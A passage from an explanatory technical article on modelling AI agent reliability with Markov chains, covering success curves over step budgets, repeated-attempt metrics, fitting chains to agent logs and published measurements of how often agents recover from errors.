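R(d) = π (I − Q^d) F s.

Fs gives the chance of eventual success from each state, and the term with Q^d subtracts the successes that would come after step d. A larger budget can't reduce the chance of success, so R(d) rises towards the eventual success R = πFs, and the gap shrinks at a rate set by ρ. In the four-state example, ρ is 0.977 and R is 80%, and the agent needs a budget of 189 steps to come within one percentage point of R.

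Plotting success against task length requires a chain that records progress, as Kemeny and Snell's model of a college does. Each year a student moves up with probability 0.7, repeats the year with probability 0.1 and flunks out with probability 0.2. The student eventually passes any one year with probability 0.7/0.9 and all four with probability (0.7/0.9)⁴, or 37%.

An agent on a task of N required steps is like a student with N years to complete. Suppose that a step which goes wrong counts as done once the agent has repaired it. The agent then loses the task on a given step with probability q(1 − c), where c is the coverage, and its chance of eventual success is

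(1 − q(1 − c))^N.

With q = 0.03 and c = 5/6, the chance of completing N clean steps is 0.995^N, which is the multiplication rule with the chance of an unrepaired error in place of the chance of any error. The three-state survival curve bends at the start because it also counts the steps spent in error, and the bend disappears when only clean steps count. Pauli and Futschik describe the general method, which assigns each state a reward and adds up the rewards. A reward of 1 for clean steps and 0 for steps in error counts only the steps that advance the task.

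| Steps | Four-state agent finishes within this budget | Agent eventually finishes a task of this required length |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 95% |
| 20 | 30% | 90% |
| 50 | 55% | 78% |
| 100 | 72% | 61% |
| 200 | 79% | 37% |

The term "reliability decay curve" has been used for two different curves. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) introduced it for a task-length curve, which plots the chance that an agent succeeds on all of several attempts against the time a human needs for the task, from under five minutes to over two hours. Tran-Truong and Le use the same name for R(d), which never decreases as d grows.

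Tran-Truong and Le point out that shrinking gains in R(d) suggest that early steps resolve the easier cases, while a stretch of growing gains suggests a barrier, such as a tool response the agent needs before it can make progress. A fixed required length is an extreme barrier, since no run can finish before step N.

An evaluation that stops every run at the same step limit mixes the two curves. With a limit of 100 steps and a task that requires 90, the agent in the example succeeds only if it spends no more than 10 steps in error. Runs that would eventually succeed spend about 7.5 steps in error on average, and some of them would reach the limit first. The measured success rate would then fall faster with task length than it would from the agent's own failures alone.

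### Repeated attempts

Benchmarks often run an agent several times on each task. The measure pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed, and pass@k is the chance that at least one does. Tran-Truong and Le show that if attempts are independent and have the same chance R of eventual success, then

pass^k = R^k and pass@k = 1 − (1 − R)^k.

The four-state agent has R = 0.8, so three attempts all succeed 51% of the time, and at least one of the three succeeds 99% of the time. Eight attempts all succeed 17% of the time.

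Attempts often share hidden conditions, such as the difficulty of the task or the wording of a prompt. Tran-Truong and Le prove that pass^k is then at least R^k and pass@k is at most 1 − (1 − R)^k, where R is the average chance of success. For k of 2 or more, equality holds only if the hidden condition makes no difference to the chance of success. This is because p^k curves upwards, so the average of the powers is larger than the power of the average. If the agent always succeeds under half of the conditions and succeeds 60% of the time under the other half, the average is 80%. Eight attempts all succeed 51% of the time, compared with 17% for independent attempts with the same average, and at least one of three succeeds 97% of the time, compared with 99%.

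Tran-Truong and Le propose the gap between the measured pass^k and R^k as a test for such hidden conditions. Khanal and colleagues quote a result in which GPT-4o, on the retail tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark for tool-using agents, succeeded on 61% of single attempts and on all eight attempts 25% of the time. Independent attempts with a common success rate would give 0.61⁸, or about 2%. The obvious hidden condition is the task itself, as in METR's results for GPT-5.

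### Changing one transition

A fitted chain can also estimate how much a local improvement, such as a fallback tool, would raise overall success. Let Δ record which entries of Q change and in what proportion, and let ε be the size of the change. Tran-Truong and Le give the first-order formula

change in R ≈ ε π F Δ F s,

which keeps the one-step chances of success fixed. The part πF is how often the run visits each state, and Fs is the chance of success from the state it moves to. Moving a small probability ε from one destination to another therefore changes R by about ε × (visits to the state) × (difference in eventual success between the destinations). Finishing counts as 1 and failing as 0, which extends the rule to changes in the chance of finishing.

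In the four-state example, an agent that starts in the clean state visits that state 40 times on average and the error state 4 times. The probability of eventual success is 0.8 from the clean state and 0.667 from the error state. The table shows four ways of moving 0.01 of probability from one transition to another.

| Change of 0.01 per step | Estimated gain in R (points) | Exact gain (points) |
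|---|---|---|
| An agent in error recovers instead of staying in error | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| An agent in error recovers instead of failing | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| A clean agent stays clean instead of making an error | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| A clean agent finishes instead of continuing | 8.0 | 5.7 |

Turning failures into recoveries helps about six times as much as speeding up recoveries by the same amount. Preventing errors helps even more, because the agent is error-free ten times as often as it is in error. The first-order formula gives too high an estimate for finishing because an extra 0.01 raises the finishing rate by half, which is too large a change for the formula to handle accurately.

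Tran-Truong and Le also derive a worst-case bound and recommend using it to decide which changes merit a new benchmark run. The bound grows with the square of the longest expected run, so it can be very loose. For an agent that recovers instead of failing, the bound is at least 39 points, while the actual gain is 3.3 points.

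## Fitting a Markov chain to agent logs

The examples so far used given rates, but a real agent's rates have to be estimated from logs. A log records the agent's trajectories and usually whether each run succeeded, but not which state the agent was in. Fitting a chain therefore means labelling each step with a state, counting the moves between states, smoothing the counts, putting intervals on the estimates and testing whether a Markov chain suits the data. TraceToChain, the program Tran-Truong and Le present in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, does all of this.

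### Labelling the steps

TraceToChain first turns each step into a list of numbers. The numbers can come from simple rules, which record the type of tool, any error code and whether the action was a retry, or from a language model that encodes the agent's written reasoning. Ward's method then groups similar steps. It starts with each step in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds least to the spread within groups. TraceToChain chooses the number of groups using the silhouette score, which measures how much closer steps are to their own group than to the nearest other group. Each group becomes a transient state, and success and failure are absorbing states. For data modelled on ReAct, a common design in which an agent alternates between reasoning and acting, the transient states were tool call, plan, retry, reflect, parsing error and wait.

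The more states a model has, the fewer visits each state gets in the same logs. The error in a state's estimated transition probabilities shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, so halving the error takes four times as many visits. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) used one state for each type of action and built automata with 7 to 43 states from the logs in twelve public datasets. An older algorithm split the same kind of logs into thousands of states, which left too few visits per state to predict the next action well.

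*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) defines states using variables that the agent's software tracks, such as whether the tests passed or how many files the agent has written. A decision tree splits the steps on whichever variable best predicts the next tool call, so nobody has to judge which steps were good. In a trial with 1,000 normal runs and 1,000 runs containing planted anomalies, the program raised many false alarms about the balance between reading and writing files. Koohestani and colleagues suspect that some states combine different kinds of behaviour, and they have not yet built the part that would split those states automatically.

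*Pro²Guard* (Wang and Sun, 2025), a system later renamed ProbGuard, defines states by facts about the world. For a simulated household robot, the states record whether a fork is in the microwave and whether the microwave is on. In the fitted chain, the probability of eventually reaching a state where both are true is 0.04 from the start and 0.34 once the fork is inside. These states come closest to clean, error and failed, since a fork in a microwave that is off is a mistake the robot can still repair. But someone has to know in advance which facts matter.

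### Counting and smoothing

Suppose ten runs have a limit of 50 steps. Eight reach the limit in the clean state, and two fail after 15 and 25 steps. Together they make 440 moves:

| From | To clean | To error | To failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 388 | 12 | 0 | 400 |
| Error | 10 | 28 | 2 | 40 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives q = 12/400 = 0.03, r = 10/40 = 0.25 and b = 2/40 = 0.05, the same rates as in the worked example of the three-state model.

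These raw shares can be misleading when a count is zero. If neither failure had happened, b would be 0, and the model would predict that the agent can work forever. Laplace smoothing prevents this by adding a small number, 1 in TraceToChain, to every count before dividing. The error row becomes 11, 29 and 3 out of 43, so r is 0.256 and b is 0.070. Smoothing raises b by 40% here because the logs contain only two failures.

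Smoothing every cell also adds a count of 1 to the move from clean to failed, which the three-state model rules out. The clean agent then fails directly with probability 1/403, or 0.25% per step, which is more than half of the agent's long-run hazard of 0.46%. Wang and Sun avoid this by adding the constant only to moves that a person has declared possible. The clean row then has counts of 389 and 13 out of 402, and q is 0.032. Koohestani and colleagues do not smooth, which suits their purpose of spotting anomalies, since their monitor should flag any move that has never happened before.

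### How much ten runs can tell

TraceToChain offers two kinds of interval. The first treats every possible set of probabilities in a row as equally likely beforehand and then updates on the counts. The result is a Dirichlet distribution for the row, and each single probability in it has a Beta distribution. The two parameters of the Beta distribution are the smoothed count of that move and the sum of the other smoothed counts in the row. For b, these are 3 and 40. The middle 95% of each distribution, with smoothing only over possible moves, is as follows:

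| Rate | Raw estimate | Smoothed estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | 0.030 | 0.032 | 0.017 to 0.052 |
| r | 0.250 | 0.256 | 0.14 to 0.39 |
| b | 0.050 | 0.070 | 0.015 to 0.162 |

The upper limit is about three times the lower limit for q and r, but eleven times for b. With q and r fixed at their raw values, T50 is 455 steps at b's lower limit and 63 steps at its upper limit. We can learn little from the ten runs about how long a task the agent can manage, even though they contain 440 steps.

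The relative standard error of b is roughly one over the square root of the number of failures, so two failures give about 70%. Reaching 10% takes about 100 failures, which at these rates means 600 errors, 20,000 clean steps and some 500 runs like these. Data with no failures are not much more informative. If all twelve errors had ended in recovery, the interval for b would run from 0.0006 to 0.084, so the agent could be almost perfect at repairs or worse than the one in the worked case.

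The second kind of interval comes from the bootstrap. The program draws ten runs at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and recalculates the rates. It does this many times to see how much the rates vary. Because it draws whole runs, it preserves any dependence between the steps of a run. In the example, about 11% of the samples would contain neither of the failed runs, so their raw estimate of b would be zero.

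Across the seven agent designs that Tran-Truong and Le analyse, the two methods give similar intervals, with a median width of about 0.11 for the Dirichlet method and 0.10 for the bootstrap. Estimates for rarely visited states are much less certain. In the ReAct data, the chance of succeeding directly from the retry state is 0.034, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.092.

Wang and Sun instead use a rule for when to stop collecting data. In their example, the chain has ten states, and they want 99% confidence that the estimated chance of reaching an unsafe state is within 0.05 of the truth. A state with 400 recorded departures needs about 1,087, and the error state in the table has 40.

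### Testing the fit

Counting transitions produces a transition matrix from any labelled data, even data that no Markov chain describes well. Tran-Truong and Le therefore accept a fitted chain only if it passes two tests.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the number of steps that successful runs took with the distribution of first-passage times the chain predicts. It measures the largest gap between the two cumulative curves, and the chain passes if the p-value is above 0.05. The other test uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC) to compare the chain with a second-order chain, in which the next state depends on the last two. A model's AIC is better when the data are more likely under it, and worse for each free parameter. With five transient states and two endings, a first-order chain has about 30 free probabilities and a second-order chain about 150. The second-order chain therefore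 has the better AIC only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than about 120.

Simulated data show that the KS test alone is not enough to check whether a first-order chain fits. Tran-Truong and Le generated 30 corpora of 300 runs each from a known first-order chain, and every corpus passed both the KS test and the AIC comparison. They then generated 15 corpora from a chain with second-order memory. The KS test rejected none of these, while the AIC comparison rejected all of them by more than 1,300 points. Memory can change the order in which an agent visits states without much changing how long it takes to succeed, and the KS test uses only that time.

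The AIC comparison may miss a chance of success that rises slowly during a run. The last two states give little more information than the last one about how far the run has progressed, so AIC may still favor a first-order chain. However, the rise would change the distribution of finishing times, which the KS test could detect.

Memory also matters for methods that multiply together an agent's confidence in each step. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), overconfidence was the main problem in short question-answering runs, but dependence between steps was also substantial in longer runs of a simulated household game.

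Passing both tests is limited evidence about failures, because the KS test uses only successful runs and so does not check when the other runs failed. With few runs, it can also miss large discrepancies.

The strongest result for TraceToChain is a test on held-out data. Tran-Truong and Le simulated 400 runs for each of seven agent designs, including ReAct and AutoGPT, then added noise to the features of each step and cut off about 5% of the runs early. For each design, they fitted a chain to half of the runs and predicted the success rate of the other half within every step budget up to 50. The largest error for each design had a median of 4.8 percentage points and a maximum of 5.3. A success rate measured on 200 runs has a standard error of up to 3.5 points, so chance alone could explain errors of this size.

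However, the simulated runs came from an absorbing Markov chain, so the result shows that the program can recover such a chain from noisy data, but not that real agents behave like one. Tran-Truong and Le leave raw logs from τ-bench and SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, for later work because the features of a step in those logs first need stable definitions.

Cho and colleagues use real logs, but they mainly measure the share of moves in unseen runs that the automaton permits, which was nearly 100%. One automaton permitted every move made by four different language models on a customer-service benchmark, which suggests that the harness and the tasks determine which moves are possible. However, two models can make the same moves at very different rates, so this measure does not test the rates q, r and b.

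### Cut-off runs, changing rates and mixed tasks

Eight of the ten runs in the example are censored, meaning they stopped at the step limit before reaching an outcome. TraceToChain and the table above correctly count the moves in these runs without assigning them an ending. Two simpler treatments give badly wrong estimates. Dropping the eight runs leaves only the two failures, and if those runs spent eight steps in error, b would be 2/8 = 0.25. Counting the eight as failures adds eight moves from clean to failed, which gives a 2% chance per step of failing directly from clean, over four times the agent's long-run hazard.

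Counting only the observed moves works if the cut-off has nothing to do with how the run is going, as with a fixed step limit. A monitor that stops runs which seem hopeless makes the estimate of b too low, because it removes the errors that were most likely to end in failure.

Estimating the rates from these counts also requires that they stay the same throughout a run. One check is to compare early steps with late ones. If three of the twelve errors came in the first half of the clean steps and nine in the second, the estimated q would rise from 0.015 to 0.045. Even with a constant q, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in seven. Tran-Truong and Le recommend dividing the data into segments if either test fails, which leaves even fewer errors in each segment.

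Pooling different tasks can produce rates that describe none of them. Suppose an agent repairs ten errors on easy tasks in 2 steps each and ten errors on hard tasks in 18 steps each. Its recovery rate per step is 0.5 on the easy tasks and 0.056 on the hard ones. The pooled rate is 20 repairs in 200 steps, or 0.1, which is closer to the rate for the hard tasks because they account for nine tenths of the steps in error.

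Differences between tasks also limit how much repeated runs can help. In Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, the variance of an average success rate over M tasks, with N runs of each, is

(τ² + w/N)/M,

where τ² is the variance of the true success chances across tasks and w is the average variance of a single run's outcome on a given task. Take an average success rate of 50% and a τ of 0.3, which makes w equal to 0.16. With 50 tasks and one run of each, the standard error is 7.1 percentage points. Ten runs of each task reduce it to 4.6 points, and no number of runs can bring it below 4.2. Running 500 tasks once each, for the same total of 500 runs, gives 2.2 points. The same reasoning applies to transition rates, so a bootstrap on logs with several runs per task should redraw whole tasks.

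### Errors that the labels miss

The hardest problem is that most automatic labels record only what a step looks like. A parsing error is easy to see in a log, but a wrong figure copied into a spreadsheet looks like any other edit. In the salad order described earlier, the mistake went uncorrected from step 3 to step 43, and a program that groups steps by tool and error code would probably have classed most of the steps in between as ordinary actions. A chain fitted to such labels may have nothing that corresponds to q, r or b.

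People can label the true state by reading the runs. Annotators did this for Duan and colleagues' recovery rates and for the first mistakes in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. Programs are much less accurate. The best configuration in *FALAT* (2026), a method for tracing a failure to the step that caused it, found the exact step in 46% of runs from algorithm-generated agent systems and 29% of runs from hand-crafted ones.

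Slightly misplaced labels affect some estimates more than others. If the labels in the example placed the start of every error one step too early, the number of steps in error would rise from 40 to 52, and the estimates would drop from 0.25 to 0.19 for r and from 0.05 to 0.04 for b. Coverage would still be 10/12 because it depends only on how each error ended, so it is safer to estimate when the timing of the labels is doubtful.

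The moment of failure is even harder to label than the start of an error. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of human-annotated runs of command-line coding agents, uses "unrecoverable" to mean only that the agent was not seen to recover from the error. An agent can keep working long after the task has become impossible to complete. If it overwrites the only copy of a file at step 10 and stops at step 40, counting every step in between as an open error gives an estimated loss rate of about 1 in 30 per step, even though the loss was immediate.

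### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model treats the agent's true state as unobserved. The states follow an ordinary Markov chain with rates such as q, r and b, and each state produces visible signs with certain probabilities. Suppose an error message appears on 5% of clean steps and 40% of steps in error, and the agent has the rates of the worked case. After one step, the agent has a 3% chance of being in error. If that step shows an error message, Bayes' rule raises the chance to 20%, and a second message on the next step raises it to 61%. Fitting the model means searching for the rates and sign probabilities that make the logs most likely, where the probability of the logs is summed over every possible sequence of hidden states.

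The logs can determine the rates q and r only if signs such as error messages are more common in one state than in the other. Otherwise, the data would look the same whatever q and r were. The next state must also depend on the present one. If q + r = 1, it does not, and the signs show no pattern over time.

Even when both conditions hold, simple statistics are not enough. Leave failure aside, and let x be the share of clean steps with an error message, y the share of steps in error with one, and π = q/(q + r) the share of time in error. In a long run, the overall share of steps with a message is (1 − π)x + πy, and the covariance between messages k steps apart is

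π(1 − π)(y − x)²(1 − q − r)^k.

Measuring these gives three numbers: the overall share, the size of the covariance and the factor by which it shrinks per step. There are four unknowns, q, r, x and y, so very different agents can match on all three:

| | q | r | Messages when clean | Messages when in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.030 | 0.250 | 5.0% | 40% |
| Agent B | 0.084 | 0.196 | 1.7% | 25% |

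Agent B makes errors nearly three times as often as agent A, but both agents show messages on 8.75% of steps, and pairs of messages at any given distance are equally common for both. Their logs differ only in longer patterns. Three messages in a row occur at 0.43% of positions for agent A and 0.33% for agent B, and telling these rates apart takes thousands of steps.

Outside information makes this much easier. If every run is known to start clean, x can be estimated directly from the first step, and a few hundred runs are enough to distinguish 5% from 1.7%. Runs with hand-labelled states can also be used to estimate x and y. Without such information, the fit does not identify which state is the error state, because the model fits equally well with the state names swapped.

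*Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir et al., 2026) fits hidden Markov models to long conversations in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 answered a series of benchmark questions. The only observation for each question was whether the answer was right. For Claude's reasoning questions, the chosen model has three hidden states, with success rates of 95%, 66% and 16%. The worst state lasted about 16 questions on average.

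The evidence for these states is weak. The three-state model made the held-out answers only about 1.24 times as likely as a one-state model did. Shuffling the answers, which should destroy any real pattern over time, hardly changed the estimated reliability. For Claude's coding questions and GPT-5.2's reasoning questions, the one-state model predicted best.

Simulations by Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues show that the choice of the number of states affects how accurately a model estimates reliability. When the data had persistent hidden states, the hidden Markov model's error was 0.0006, compared with 0.0075 for a model that assumed independent answers. When the answers were independent, the hidden Markov model's error was 0.0217, compared with 0.0080 for the other model.

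State merging is another way to find states that the labels do not show. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) use a language model to sort each action and observation into categories, then arrange the runs in a tree and merge points from which the runs continue in similar ways. Two steps with the same label can remain separate states if the runs tend to continue differently after them. They applied this to an agent that tries to break into vulnerable Linux machines, with 20 runs on each of twelve machines. On one machine, every path in the fitted chain led to success. If all 20 runs there succeeded, a 95% interval for the agent's chance of failing, calculated like the interval for b, still extends to 16%.

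## How often agents recover, and how fast

An agent's measured recovery rate on the same kind of run can vary widely depending on what the researcher counts as recovery. The test can be whether the agent's next step is sound again, whether the agent has removed the error, or whether it eventually solves the task. Only some of these tests measure the r and c of the three-state model.

### Removing the error

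Duan and colleagues count an error as repaired once the agent has undone it or found a valid way around it. Their dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs. Agents built on three models worked in browsers and desktop programs, and an agent built on GPT-5 worked on websites. Two language models marked the errors independently, and three researchers checked every mark. For each error, the annotators specified what the screen or page must show for the error to count as repaired, and recorded the first step that met this condition. Failed repair attempts count as part of the same error, but a mistake that comes back after a successful repair counts as a new one.

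This rule gives the recovery rates mentioned earlier, 54.8% on desktop tasks (659 of 1,202 errors) and 32.8% on web tasks (66 of 201). The gap is weak evidence that websites themselves make recovery harder, because the web runs used a different model and harness, and their logs had no screenshots in which an annotator could see a repair.

| Model | Runs | Errors per run | Errors repaired | Unrepaired errors per run |
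|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop | 304 | 1.93 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop | 339 | 1.01 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5, desktop | 343 | 0.79 | 60.9% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5, web | 273 | 0.74 | 32.8% | 0.49 |

The last column is the loss per required step, q(1 − c), summed over a run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 left a third as many unrepaired errors as its predecessor because it made about half as many errors and left 34% of them unrepaired instead of 54%. The two improvements contributed almost equally. Kimi K2.5 repaired a smaller share of its errors than Sonnet 4.5 but made fewer, so the two left about the same number unrepaired.

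Small models do much worse. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) had a stronger model judge ordinary runs of Qwen3-8B on two tests of tool use. The agent later repaired 18.7% of its wrong steps, and it repaired every error in 14.2% of the runs that had errors. On τ²-bench, where 29% of steps were wrong, it repaired every error in only 3.4% of the runs that had errors.

Successful repairs usually come quickly. In ReInBench the median time from error to repair was two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. The longest repairs took 78 and 48 steps, and a single recovery rate is unlikely to produce both the short medians and these long repairs. In the three-state model an open error ends at each step with probability r + b, so a median of two steps requires r + b to be at least 0.29. At that rate the longest of the 600 desktop repairs with known timing would probably have taken about 20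 steps, and the chance of even one lasting 78 would be below one in a hundred million. The chance of a web repair lasting 48 steps is also small, about one in 800. Agents seem to leave some errors almost at once and stay in others much longer, so a model needs at least two error states.

The medians also cover only the errors that agents repaired. This would not matter in the three-state model, where repaired and fatal errors last equally long on average, but in a real run an unrepaired error often stays open until the run stops. Suppose an agent repairs 55 of 100 errors after 4 steps each and leaves the other 45 open for 15 steps each. It makes 55 repairs in 895 steps of error, so r is about 0.06, far below the value that a short median suggests. ReInBench's "not recovered" label is also broader than the failed state, since a repair may still have been possible when the run ended.

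Some errors are recognizably harder to repair as soon as they happen. Duan and colleagues trained a program, ReCoF, to predict from the last few steps whether an agent would repair the error it had just made. On 238 desktop errors it was right about 75% of the time, while always predicting a repair would have been right about 61% of the time. After repairing one error, agents repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked, but some types of error, such as typing in the wrong field, may also just be easier to fix each time. Under either explanation, r varies between errors in a run.

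Agents completed the task more often when they repaired every error, but the link is weaker than the three-state model assumes. Among 727 runs with at least one error, agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they repaired every error, 18.0% where they repaired some, and 20.6% where they repaired none. The model doesn't allow an agent to complete a task with an error unrepaired, so some of the marked errors cannot have mattered to the result. The 40% of runs that failed even though every marked error was repaired did so because annotators missed errors or the agent never finished the work.

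### Taking a sound step again

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* comes with TRAVERSE, a set of human-checked labels that can be used to compare recovery by step with recovery by outcome. The labels cover 2,518 runs, made up of 1,851 attempts at command-line tasks (which the paper calls computer use), 565 attempts to fix real software bugs, and 102 analyses of biological data. Two annotators looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed substantially, with a Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement) of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was.

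Under these rules, a step is wrong if it commits the agent to something, was a bad choice given the evidence the agent had then, and leads away from any path that could still solve the task. Every step in the software and computer-use runs is labeled as correct or wrong, so we can count how often a wrong step follows a correct one and how often it follows another wrong one.

These counts define the three-state chain with b = 0, since the labels contain no failed state. For software, q is 0.030 and r is 1 − 0.404 = 0.596. The long-run share of correct steps is therefore r/(q + r) = 0.596/0.626, or 95%. A streak of wrong steps lasts 1/r ≈ 1.7 steps on average.

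| | Software | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong, after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step wrong, after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Correct steps in the long run, from the chain | 95.2% | 88.8% |
| Correct steps in the labels | 95.7% | 89.1% |
| Mean streak of wrong steps, from the chain | 1.7 steps | 2.4 steps |
| Runs with a mistake that solved the task | 72% | 19% |
| Failed runs whose last step looked correct | 70.7% | 87.6% |

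The chain reproduces the share of correct steps to within half a percentage point, but this barely tests the chain. Within a run, moves into and out of error alternate, so their counts differ by at most one. The share the chain predicts is therefore roughly the observed share, whatever order the steps came in.

Counting runs without any mistake is a better test, and the chain does poorly on it. The average computer-use run had 31 steps, and a chain that errs after 5.3% of correct steps would get through 31 steps without a mistake about 19% of the time, but the annotators found no mistake in 55% of these runs. For software, the chain's figure is about 40% and the annotators' is 54%. Some of the gap comes from differences in run length. The rest suggests that mistakes cluster in certain runs, so the 5.3% rate averages over tasks where agents hardly ever err and tasks where they err often. Clustering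 also accounts for part of the jump from 5.3% to 58.1%, although a wrong step may itself make the next one more likely to be wrong.

The paper counts a run as recovered only if it solves the task, and agents recovered in 30.5% of the runs with a first mistake. They return to a correct step far more often. The chain gives a 99% chance of at least one correct step within five steps of a wrong one in software, and 93% in computer use. The long-run rate of correct steps is also much higher than the rate of solved tasks. With b at zero, the chain predicts that agents end clean about 95% of the time in software and 89% in computer use, however long the task, but the agents solved fewer than half of the 2,518 tasks.

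The reason is that each label covers only its own step. A wrong figure in a spreadsheet stays wrong however many correct steps follow it. About 84% of failed runs in software and computer use ended on a step that looked correct. This figure includes failures in which the annotators could find no mistake, which end on a correct step by definition. Without them, the share is still about 70%. In computer use, the last step of a failed run was correct 87.6% of the time, almost the same as the 89.1% for all steps. The last step is therefore almost no help in telling whether the run succeeded, and a return to correct-looking steps is not enough to show recovery.

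Scoring by outcome avoids this mistake, but it mixes the agent's ability to repair errors with everything else that affects whether it solves the task. The paper attributes the difference between 72% and 19% to feedback. A failing test reveals a bug the agent overlooked and a passing one confirms the fix, while a command line often gives no confirmation. But part of the difference may arise because command-line tasks are harder to finish even for agents that have made no mistake. Outcome scoring also leaves out 588 failed runs, 43% of all failures, in which no single step was the first mistake. And a solved run may have done lasting damage along the way, as the paper's safety audit found in a few cases.

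### What failed runs can show

Wang and colleagues had a language model read 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems in full and record the earliest error that led to each failure, any evidence against it, and any response. The error occurred early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 68 runs (72%), something the agents had seen or written before the failure contradicted the error, but an agent acted on that evidence in only 7 of them. Agents, tools or checkers flagged a problem in 29 runs. Agents responded in some way in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. Four responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief that had caused the error.

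The 34 unsuccessful responses do not show that coverage is zero, because the sample contains only failed runs. If a response had removed the error completely, the run would often have succeeded and so would not have been in the sample. An agent that repairs most of its errors could therefore produce the same 34 responses. Some runs contain signs of repair. In 11 cases, the fault that Wang and colleagues recorded came later than the step that human annotators had blamed. In most of these, the agents had repaired the earlier error and then failed because of a different one.

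The early origin also needs care because errors lengthen runs. In one example from Wang and colleagues, an agent sent a question to the wrong coworker and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A mistake made halfway through the useful work of such a run would appear near the run's beginning. In addition, a language model identified the origins, with no check on how far human annotators would agree, although its choices fell within one step of the human label in 59% of the runs that had one.

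The study establishes that when agents failed to make a repair, the information they needed was often already in the record. It cannot show whether successful runs contain unused evidence just as often.

### Starting agents from an error

Logs that include successes have a different weakness, which is that hard tasks cause both more errors and fewer successes. Some of ReInBench's gap between 60.0% and 20.6% may therefore reflect the difficulty of the tasks rather than the repairs. A log also contains only one outcome per run, so researchers can't see how the same run would have ended without the error. They can avoid both problems by restoring a saved state and letting agents continue from it.

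In *AndroidFlux*, Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) located the first error in various models' runs on phone app tasks. They replayed the recorded actions on a simulated phone, then handed the phone and the history to another agent either just before the error or just after it. The table gives that agent's success rates on the larger of their two sets, 312 cases in which a language model had located the error. People checked a sample of the located steps and found about 91% to be right.

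| Agent | Takes over before the error | Takes over after the error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-7B | 40.4% | 27.2% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 36.9% | 29.5% | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 58.3% | 0.94 |
| Gemini Flash 3.0 | 41.4% | 39.7% | 0.96 |
| Gemini Flash 3.0 with MobileRun | 69.9% | 67.0% | 0.96 |

The ratio is a rough estimate of coverage, the probability c that an agent repairs an error. If the agent then does as well as if the error had never happened, its success rate after the error is c times its rate before. The estimate is probably somewhat high, because an agent that takes over before the error sometimes makes the same mistake. It also applies only to errors that Lim and colleagues judged recoverable, and it leaves out immediate losses.

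Agents that do about equally well from the start of a task can differ greatly in how often they recover from errors. On the 80 tasks in the smaller, human-checked set, GUI-Owl-32B succeeded on 53.8% from the start and Gemini Flash 3.8 on 51.3%. After an inherited error, GUI-Owl-32B succeeded on 26.3% and Gemini Flash 3.8 on 53.8%.

The last two rows of the table bear on whether the harness affects recovery. The TRAVERSE paper found the same pattern of failure under four harnesses and concluded that recovery depends on the task and its feedback, not on the harness. But on the human-checked cases, wrapping Gemini Flash 3.0 in MobileRun, a framework that makes the agent reassess the screen and revise its plan, raised its success after an error from 27.5% to 67.5%. These findings may both be true, because most of what MobileRun added was general skill at the tasks. On the larger set, it raised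 success after the error by 27 points and success from just before the error by 29 points, leaving the ratio of the two unchanged. MobileRun may still help with repair in particular, since the ratio rose from 0.84 to 1.02 on the human-checked cases, but only 65 of those cases allow the comparison.

Errors that an agent has already failed to repair are much harder to recover from. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu and colleagues had six agents resume their own failed runs on long desktop tasks, starting 0 to 25 steps after the mistake, without telling them that anything was wrong. Each agent had three attempts per case. GPT 5.5 did best, succeeding at least once in 25.5% of cases at its best starting point, while Claude Opus 4.8 never exceeded 7.7%. When GPT 5.5 started right after the mistake, it solved 20.1% of cases in at least one of its three attempts, so its success rate per attempt was between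 7%, if attempts are independent, and 20%, if all three always end alike.

These figures are far lower than the 54.8% in ReInBench, but they measure the chance of a repair on a second try, for errors that survived the first. Hu and colleagues define the mistake as the earliest action that the agent did not undo, and they take it only from failed runs, so the test excludes every error that the agent repaired the first time. GPT 5.5 did no worse when it resumed later. Its rate stayed between 19% and 26% at all six starting points, as a constant r would suggest. However, the cases are not the same at each point, because only long failed runs have a state 25 steps after the mistake.

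Training can improve repair. Hu and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-35B on 8,577 runs that begin with a failure and end in a verified recovery. When resuming right after one of the untrained model's mistakes, its rate of success within three attempts rose from 1.2% to 4.7%. On ordinary tasks from a clean start, the rate rose from 9.2% to 24.5%, compared with 13.8% after training on an equal amount of error-free work. Neither the untrained model nor the one trained on recoveries solved any tasks when resuming 20 or more steps after a mistake.

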